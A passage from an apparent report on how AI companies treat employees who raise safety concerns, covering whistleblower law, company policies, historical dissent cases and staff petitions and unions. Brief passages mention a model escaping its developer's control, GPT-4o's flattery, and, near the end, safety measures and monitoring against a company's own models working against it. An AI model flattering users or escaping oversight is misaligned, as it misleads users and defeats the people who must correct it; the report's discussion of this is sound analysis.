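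An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty can silence more people than a strict rule. Suppose a researcher has ten kinds of contact with outside evaluators, and the company would regard two of them as serious violations. Each contact has a value of 1 to her, dismissal has a value of -50, and the company dismisses people for a quarter of serious violations. If she knows which two contacts the company forbids, she avoids those and continues the other eight.

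If she doesn't know which two they are, each contact has a 20% chance of being a violation, and so a 5% chance of getting her fired. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the contact is worth, so she gives up all ten. A colleague with savings and a good outside offer, who would lose only 15 by being dismissed, faces an expected loss of 0.75 and carries on with all ten, including the two the company wants to stop. Vague rules therefore deter cautious employees even from permitted contacts, but do little to stop bold ones from breaking the rules.

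The letter asked for rules that are both clear and open. If OpenAI banned all contact with outsiders, the rule would be clear, but evaluators would learn nothing from employees. OpenAI could publish the rules the letter asked for without revealing anything about the three researchers, so its wish to keep employment matters private is no reason to delay.

Colleagues sometimes speak up after a dismissal. More than 2,600 Google employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed a petition in support of Gebru, and Sundar Pichai apologised for how her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. Employees could see from Gebru's account roughly what she had done, and many thought it was reasonable. Signing in large numbers also gave them some protection. At OpenAI, by contrast, thezvi found that current staff had not commented on the October dismissals.

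### Evidence of a chilling effect

The evidence that the October dismissals have silenced people at OpenAI is testimony, nearly all from people who have left. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but people who sympathise with him are the most likely to contact him, and he believes the company wronged him. Within days of the news, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the dismissals would chill any dissent by employees.

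Similar complaints predate the October case. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, according to Fortune. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered fit to publish. The chilling effect may have come more from commercial caution than from fear after a particular dismissal. If fear was already widespread in 2024, some of the silence in late 2026 may have little to do with Korbak and his colleagues.

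No published study has measured how many employees of AI companies stopped speaking up after seeing a colleague fired. In the 2011 American survey, many workers who had kept quiet about wrongdoing said they did so because they feared retaliation, but the survey did not compare the same workplace before and after a firing.

OpenAI could make that comparison itself by counting how many safety concerns employees raised in the three months before and after October 1, how many they raised anonymously, and how many people outside the approved list asked to speak to an assessor. If signed reports fell while anonymous ones rose, that would be a strong sign that employees were afraid. If both fell, the cause would be harder to determine, because according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that autumn, so employees may have had less to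 report.

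## What the law and company policies protect

Most American employers can dismiss or reassign people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and disagreeing with the boss is usually a permitted reason. If a researcher keeps arguing that a model needs more testing, the company may lawfully move her to another team for doing so, even if it openly gives that as the reason.

An employee has more protection if she reports that the company has broken a law, or warns of a danger that a statute specifically covers, than if she only gives an opinion. A researcher who says "We should wait another month" is giving an opinion about a release. If she expresses the same worry by saying "We are skipping a test that our published safety rules require," she may be reporting a legal violation, because California now requires the largest AI developers to follow their own published rules. She generally doesn't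 have to be right about the violation, as long as she has reasonable grounds for believing it.

### When a change of duties counts as retaliation

The leading U.S. case on changed duties is the Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). In 1997 the railway hired Sheila White, the only woman in her department, as a track labourer and soon assigned her to drive the forklift. She complained that her supervisor kept saying women shouldn't work there and had insulted her in front of male colleagues. The railway suspended him for ten days, but it also moved her from the forklift to ordinary track work, on the grounds that a "more senior man" should have the cleaner job.

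White took her complaint to a federal agency. In December the railway suspended her without pay for insubordination, then decided she had not been insubordinate and gave her back pay for the 37 days. A jury awarded her $43,500.

The railway argued that forklift driving and track work were part of the same job description, and that she had got her wages back. The Court rejected both arguments. An employer's action can be retaliation if it might well have discouraged a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint of discrimination. Track work was harder and dirtier, and the forklift job carried more prestige. Many people would also find a month without pay a serious hardship, even if the money came later.

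Petty slights don't count. The Court thought that not inviting an employee to lunch would normally be trivial, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helped her career might not be. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who loses her place in launch reviews has a better claim than one whose manager has stopped chatting to her. Losing computing power should also count if she can't do her research without it, although she might have to persuade a judge that this was more than an ordinary budget decision.

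White's case was about discrimination. For whistleblower claims under state law, California courts use a slightly different test. They ask whether the change materially affected the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. A move on full pay can still meet that test. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), a district moved a school principal to a smaller school with the same title and salary. A California appeal court revived her claim because the new post offered an ambitious principal less of a challenge.

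### Whether the employer must mean to punish

The railway did not dispute its motive before the Supreme Court, so White's case gives little guidance on how to prove one. The Court took up that question in 2024, in *Murray v. UBS*. According to LexPlug's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC Case Brief*, Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank in 2011 and had to certify his reports to customers. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, then recommended dismissing him or moving him to a job that involved no certification. The traders didn't want him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012, during what it described as wider job cuts.

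Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The jury awarded him $903,300, according to the law firm Miller Nash, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

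This matters for sidelining because managers may move a critic without feeling any hostility. The Court gave the example of an employer who believes that a whistleblower might be happier in a job without reporting duties, and that kind motive would not be a defence. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard.

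Murray won this point, but in February 2025 the appeals court found a different fault in the jury's instructions and ordered a new trial, 13 years after UBS fired him.

### California's law on AI safety reports

The most important American law for AI safety staff is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester should qualify, but an economist or a salesperson probably wouldn't. An outside evaluator doesn't seem to qualify either, because they aren't the company's employee.

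Such an employee can report two kinds of concern. One is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Few of the known disputes at AI companies would meet this definition. Flattery by GPT-4o and erotica on ChatGPT almost certainly wouldn't. The statute also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which rules out most objections to a Pentagon contract.

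The other kind of concern is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which doesn't have to put anyone in danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no developer may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows the framework well can often turn a vague worry into a protected report by identifying the commitment the company is about to break. Companies could respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

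The statute protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. The largest developers must also let protected employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. A company could not lawfully leave such a report unanswered for months, as Google did with Alex Turner's proposal.

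An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to how the company treated her, and the company then faces the same heavy burden of proof as UBS did. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her lawyers. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend such an order. Staff outside SB 53's definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mostly protects reports of legal violations, not warnings about dangers that break no law.

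Nobody can yet say how well SB 53 works. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until January 2027.

### Federal and European law

The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

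The bill would cover current employees, former employees and contractors in any role. It would protect them when they report federal violations, or substantial and specific dangers to which the company failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the phrase "appropriately respond", because a company could cite almost any response, however weak, to claim that the employee had no protection. They also want the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations, provide for temporary court orders, and protect staff whose visas depend on their employer.

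Congress could also weaken the existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a separate package that would replace California's frontier safety rules with federal ones. If it passed, employees could no longer report breaches of the California rules, even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. The directive comes closer to describing sidelining than the American statutes do, since its examples of retaliation include a transfer of duties, withheld training and ostracism. Once employees show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for instance if they reported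 a breach officially and nobody took appropriate action in time.

But it still requires a breach of EU law or reasonable grounds to suspect one, so it doesn't protect an employee who merely considers a release unwise. It also works through the national laws of EU members. A researcher in San Francisco would struggle to use it, and Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, also outside the EU.

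### What the companies promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects good-faith concerns about any risk of harm from the company's products, including gaps in testing or the launch process. It defines retaliation to include demotion, "reducing your responsibilities" and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone, so on paper it covers many ways of sidelining employees that the law allows.

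It also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a manager might use to describe an unwelcome reassignment. It doesn't mention computing power or budgets, though a researcher could argue that cutting them reduces her responsibilities.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from complaints of retaliation. Its Compliance team reviews a safety concern with experts to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but under the policy this review is not a formal investigation. It may go no further if the right executives considered the evidence, even if they made a bad decision. OpenAI does investigate credible complaints of retaliation, because it counts retaliation as misconduct. The investigator discusses the findings with HR, then reports to "the appropriate manager"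 to agree on the outcome.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the previous version. But it found no way to appeal, no clear independence from executives, and nothing that makes the promises legally binding beyond what statutes already require. It also noted that the policy promises an update within 30 days but not the monthly updates in SB 53, although OpenAI may send them in practice.

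The other companies have published much less. Anthropic had released a policy by January 2026, but only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and AIWI's assessment doesn't cover how the released policy defines retaliation. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a private policy for its employees. AIWI found no published policy from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Google's rules against retaliation cover cancelling an employee's project.

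| Company | Public policy, January 2026 | Reassignment | Loss of resources | Exclusion from meetings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | If it reduces responsibilities | Not named | If part of deliberate isolation | Investigators, then HR and a manager |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety policy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer (2025 rules) |
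| Google DeepMind | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Independent ratings add little. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares the five companies on openness and finds that none publishes the outcomes of its whistleblowing system, such as how many reports it received and what happened next. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade, with Meta in fourth place, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades cover overall safety, so a company could score well and still treat its critics badly.

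### What employers can reasonably protect

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. The argument serves the companies' interests, but the risk is real. A safety report may have to describe how an unreleased model works or how to misuse it, and a rival or a foreign government would want that information. OpenAI (2026) therefore distinguishes raising a concern from revealing secrets, and forbids the latter except in legally protected disclosures.

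SB 53 mostly resolves this conflict by limiting who may receive a report. The attorney general can read about a dangerous model without the public learning how to build one, and the statute exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Keeping the complaints policy itself secret is harder to justify. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

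OpenAI's January policy also listed the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. This partly supports the company's claim that its rules were clear before the October dismissals, at least about using Signal.

Employers also need to be able to end an argument. If every objector could keep their post until satisfied, a company with 20 safety researchers might never release anything. Colleagues who can no longer work together also sometimes have to be separated. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to accept that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair if the decision-makers have really considered the objection.

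A private settlement can suit both sides. The employee gets money and a reference without waiting as long as Murray has, and the company avoids a trial. Colleagues and the public learn nothing about what happened, but SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from making protected reports to the authorities.

### A researcher moved after two months

Suppose that in March a safety researcher at a large California developer objects to a release. In May the company moves her to a product team at the same salary, and she loses her place in launch reviews and her access to unreleased models. Her legal position depends mainly on what she said when she objected and whom she said it to.

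| What she said | To whom | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| The release is premature | Her manager | Probably none by law, though a policy like OpenAI's would forbid retaliation |
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Her manager | Yes |
| Tests show that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons | Attorney general | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is specific and substantial |
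| The same | A journalist or outside evaluator | Not under SB 53 |
| The Pentagon will use the model lawfully but wrongly | Her manager | Probably none |

Her new job looks worse to a reasonable safety researcher, for much the same reasons as White's did. If she reported the skipped test, the dispute will therefore probably be about whether her report caused the change. Another California law, SB 497, helps her. Gitau and colleagues explain that it creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. The presumption is part of California's general whistleblower law, which she can use alongside SB 53. If the company had waited until July to change her job, she would have had to prove the link herself.

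The company can still win if it has good records. For example, it may have decided in February to move two of its six safety researchers, and one of the six objected in March. If a February document names her, her objection can't have caused the move. If the document gives only the number, and the head of research chose her in April because meetings had become "difficult", her objection probably contributed. The company would then have to show clearly that it would have chosen her anyway, perhaps because only she had the skills the product team needed.

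The move might also reduce her protection in future. SB 53 covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and she may no longer qualify on the product team. If she notices a dangerous model next year, she might have to rely on the general law, which helps only if she can identify a violation.

### What a court cannot give back

This researcher has no back pay to recover because her salary never changed, so the federal bill's doubling of back pay would not help her. She would have to rely on compensation for other harm, such as distress or damage to her career.

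If she had resigned or lost her job, it would have been hard to predict how much she could recover, because courts have not settled how much of an employee's unearned shares back pay should cover. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. A remedy based on salary alone could therefore leave out about half of what she lost.

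A judge could order the company to return the employee to her old post, perhaps within weeks if she asks for temporary relief. By then the model may already be on sale, since the order would protect her job but wouldn't make the company act on her objection. Her successor has learned to run the tests, so the company needs her less than it did in March. She might regain her login or her place in a specific meeting, but a judge can't re-rank a company's research projects every two months to make sure hers get enough chips.

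Trust is even harder to protect. Her manager is now a potential witness against her, and company lawyers may have told him to be careful about what he writes to her. Colleagues who used to mention their doubts over lunch may worry about having to repeat them in court. She can attend every launch review and find that others have already settled the important questions.

The law may help the critic more before the company moves her than afterwards. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance that she would leave, moving her first cost the company 16 and conceding cost 20. A legal claim that added more than 4 to the expected cost of moving her would make conceding the better choice for the company. But damages on the scale of Murray's would be negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on staff shares. Its managers may be more afraid of having to show a court their emails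 about her.

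## How some dissenters kept or regained influence

Allan McDonald regained his influence without going to court. He ran the project at Morton Thiokol that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning, because cold stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters. They did not want to launch below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's experts on the seals, had warned in writing six months earlier that a seal failure could kill the crew.

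NASA officials objected to the advice. Four Thiokol managers then talked privately and overruled the engineers. McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

In February McDonald spoke up at a closed hearing of the presidential commission investigating the accident, after a NASA manager had given an incomplete account of that evening. He and Boisjoly both later testified. Thiokol then moved McDonald out of his job. It gave Boisjoly the title of seal coordinator but, by his account, kept him away from NASA and from the redesign of the seals. Thiokol denied punishing anyone.

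The commission's chairman criticised Thiokol in May, and Congressman Edward Markey introduced a resolution to bar the company from future NASA contracts because of how it had treated the engineers. Thiokol relented, made McDonald a vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. The redesigned boosters flew on all 110 remaining shuttle missions.

Boisjoly did not recover in the same way. Some colleagues blamed him for endangering the company and their jobs. He went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his old work. He sued Thiokol, but a judge dismissed the case in 1988. He spent much of his later career lecturing on engineering ethics.

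Markey's threat protected both men, so it can't explain why they fared differently. Thiokol probably needed McDonald more, because he had managed the whole project and NASA had reason to trust a redesign led by someone who had refused to sign off on the launch. Boisjoly's colleagues hadn't forgiven him, and Congress couldn't change that by pressing Thiokol to give him a job.

### Google's military contracts, in 2018 and since

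In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to give up Project Maven, under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, roughly 5% of the staff, and about a dozen people resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

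Google could easily afford this. Press reports put the first contract at $15 million or less. Internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year, but even that was only about 0.2% of the company's annual revenue at the time. Google could also let the contract expire instead of breaking it.

The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. The system has reportedly helped select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

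Google's staff had much less success in 2026. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use. More than 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed by that Thursday evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Both companies soon accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway. The letter that Google staff sent Sundar Pichai in April had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a researcher told Nolan. That was about 0.5% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company, a tenth of the share that had opposed Maven. More than 20 of the early signatories were directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), but their seniority did not make up for the small number of signatures.

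The drop in signatures may not explain the different outcome. By 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them, so Google had much more to lose by turning the contract down. Organising had also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so a successful protest can make the next one harder to organise. She also thought that layoffs had weakened staff throughout the industry.

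In 2024, between the two letters, Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it shares with Amazon to supply the Israeli government and military, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The contract was far larger than Maven, and Google had signed it three years earlier. Some protesters had also occupied offices, which gave Google a reason to fire them that it did not have with the Maven signatories.

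The firings also created at least one new opponent. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who stopped work in protest in 2026, first heard of Nimbus because Google had fired people over it, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### The threat to leave OpenAI together

The OpenAI staff who demanded Sam Altman's return in November 2023 succeeded within five days of his dismissal. The board removed him on a Friday. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and on Monday hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of the 770 employees eventually signed, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

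The employees had leverage because the board stood to lose nearly the whole company if they left, while they stood to lose very little. Shares usually give employees a reason to stay and keep quiet, but here they gave staff a reason to revolt. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil would probably stop the sale.

This is strong evidence that a collective threat can work, but a poor guide to what happens when employees oppose their executives. The signatories wanted their chief executive back, and several senior managers signed with them. The chief executive's friends helped collect signatures, and the largest investor offered all the staff jobs. Staff who want to stop a launch can't expect that kind of help.

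The figure above 90% doesn't measure how convinced each signatory was. Obsolete spoke to at least one who changed their mind after learning more. A few people apparently didn't sign, including Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Transformer identified them while writing about departures, so it would probably have missed any non-signers who stayed.

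The threat to quit is much weaker when employees leave one at a time, as Leike's departure shows. He also had a ready alternative, since Anthropic hired him within two weeks, but OpenAI still broke up his team.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes AI researchers' unusual power to their scarcity. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, although the number has since grown. He thinks AI company executives privately agree that their staff are powerful. But he accepts that a single employee may not be able to stop a release, because company leaders control the budgets.

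### Letters from federal scientists

Threatening to quit gives employees no leverage over an employer that wants fewer staff. In June 2025, while the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce, employees of two agencies published letters of dissent three weeks apart. More than 300 people at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, protested against the cancellation of about 2,100 grants, among other things. More than 200 at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused their leaders of ignoring science and creating a culture of fear.

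NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the letter contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive, and he later met some of the signatories. The EPA put about 140 employees on leave within days, saying it had no tolerance for staff who undermined the administration's agenda. At the end of August it began firing some of them and suspended many others without pay.

Both groups worked for the same government under much the same employment law, so the difference probably came from the people in charge. The NIH staff had also written their letter with their director, Bhattacharya, in mind. They called it the Bethesda Declaration, after the Great Barrington Declaration, which he had co-written in 2020 to protest pandemic lockdowns. Punishing them for following his example would have made him look like a hypocrite.

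This did not protect everyone permanently. In November 2025 the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the main organisers, on leave, which she regarded as retaliation. A comparison of the two agencies that summer would therefore have made dissent at the NIH look safer than it was.

Neither letter had much effect on policy. Less than three weeks after the EPA letter, the agency announced that it would close its research office, which the signatories had defended. The NIH did restore many grants, but mainly because a court ordered it to.

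### The petition to pace AI

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI research might soon become so automated that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress if it became necessary. They asked nothing of their employers and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

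*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserved a copy of the list from launch day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 when Willison wrote about it, and it later reached 1,386. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduced his figures.

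| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the final total was 8–10% of all staff at such companies. For that to be right, the companies would have employed only about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, far fewer than Trask counted on LinkedIn at three companies alone. LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable way to count staff, but about 5% is the better estimate. The share among researchers was probably higher, since senior scientists are prominent on the list.

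The petition is a doubtful example of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names. Some may not have known that their bosses would sign, and others may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers.

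The US government has not done what the petition asked. At the end of September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, although he also said the United States and China had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A Pentagon official compared a slowdown to unilateral disarmament, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. The executives who backed the petition probably made it safer for their staff to sign, but they also exposed it to suspicions like Vance's.

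On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would welcome slower development. On September 28 OpenAI announced that it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had raised safety concerns, a reason few AI companies have ever publicly given for delaying a release.

Events other than the petition also contributed to this. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Altman before the petition came out, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and inquiries by lawmakers added to the pressure in September.

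Signing the petition doesn't seem to have harmed anyone's career. OpenAI did dismiss Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni within days of announcing the delay. One commentator whom thezvi quotes considered the three central to OpenAI's biggest safety developments of recent months, including the petition. But OpenAI is not known to have punished any of the hundreds of colleagues who also signed.

### Unions

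None of the leading AI companies has recognised a union for its researchers, although DeepMind's London staff may be close to changing that. Their campaign became public in May 2026, when 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. Several news outlets reported that staff had voted to unionise, but Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that no such vote had taken place, and only existing union members had taken part in the ballot.

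The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also want employees to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some have discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep working but do nothing that might significantly improve products such as Gemini. A strike like this would threaten Google much more than a petition, because the company would miss out on improvements for as long as it lasted.

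Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). About 1,200 London staff are now due to vote, and the unions will win if more people vote for recognition than against it. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers argue employees could then negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over whether they should work on particular contracts or technologies. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) likewise notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters like working conditions. If Google's lawyers are right, the company would not have to negotiate over the right to refuse a project even if the unions won the ballot. If enough specialists used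 that right, Google might struggle to carry out a contract, though the right itself would not cancel one.

The unions could easily lose the ballot. In November the British staff of the video game developer Rockstar voted on recognition after four months of meetings between managers and union representatives. Turnout was 93.2%, and 75.3% voted against, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar's UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. High pay and shares have traditionally kept unions weak in technology companies, and DeepMind's staff receive both. In the United States only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

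The campaign has had some results. According to Steinhorn, Liguori resigned in October and published her employment contract, which barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for life, and the company has since been looking at changing that clause for existing staff. Employees also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the organisers. Her account relies on supporters of the union, and Google has not yet changed the contracts. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces.

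### Six conditions and where they failed

Six circumstances recur in the successful cases, but each of them was also present in at least one failure.

| Condition | Seems to have helped | Was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | OpenAI, 2023: over 90% of staff | Google walkout, 2018: about 20% of staff, but no seat on the board |
| Scarce skills | OpenAI, 2023 | Jeff Dean, 2026: Google wanted to keep him but signed the Pentagon contract |
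| Another employer ready to hire | OpenAI, 2023: Microsoft | Leike, 2024: Anthropic |
| An outside authority | McDonald, 1986: Congress | Boisjoly, 1986: Congress |
| Objecting before the decision | OpenAI's delayed model, 2026 | Thiokol's engineers, 1986 |
| An affordable demand | Project Maven, 2018 | Thiokol's engineers, 1986 |

The OpenAI revolt had almost every condition in its favour, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Large numbers of dissenters and scarce skills probably reinforce each other. A company can replace one brilliant researcher, or several hundred ordinary programmers, more easily than most of the people who know how to train its models.

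The Google walkout suggests that mass protest works best for modest demands. Google gave up forced arbitration, a small concession, but refused to put an employee representative on the board, which would have given staff a say in later decisions. Employers probably grant minor requests most often, so a long list of concessions may be weak evidence that employees could stop something the company strongly wants to do.

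Thiokol's engineers are a hard case for any theory of successful dissent. They understood the seals better than anyone at NASA, they objected the evening before the Challenger launch, and they asked only to wait for warmer weather. They lost because the launch needed only a signature from Thiokol, and when McDonald withheld his, someone else could sign. A safety researcher who is asked to approve a release is in the same position if her manager can approve it instead.

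The presidential commission found that the engineers' objection also never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch. McDonald found an outside authority willing to listen only after the seven astronauts had died.

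## Staying or leaving, and what the automation of research changes

An employee who keeps losing arguments has to decide whether to stay. Staying preserves access to models, data and colleagues, but leaving makes it easier to speak freely. AI safety researchers disagree about which does more good, and the choice gets harder as AI takes over more of the work that makes employees difficult to replace.

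### Ten people with a small budget

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that a few worried employees can do a lot of good even if their leaders barely share their concerns. Shlegeris imagined a rushed company that pays lip service to the risks of AI, where ten employees take seriously the danger that the company's own models might work against it, but the company does not. The ten have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and they keep their jobs because putting up with them is easier than firing them.

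Shlegeris thought these ten could substantially reduce the risk by collecting evidence of danger, adding safety measures and doing research. The measures would have to be cheap and easy to comply with, because the company would reverse anything that made colleagues' work harder. In the worked example, the company would lose 20 by conceding to the critic. It would lose almost nothing by granting what the ten ask for, so they need hardly any leverage.

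Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. AI companies run complicated systems, and even finding out how one works means bothering the people who built it. He allowed a possible exception for software that checks records of what AI systems did inside the company afterward, because hardly anyone has to wait for it.

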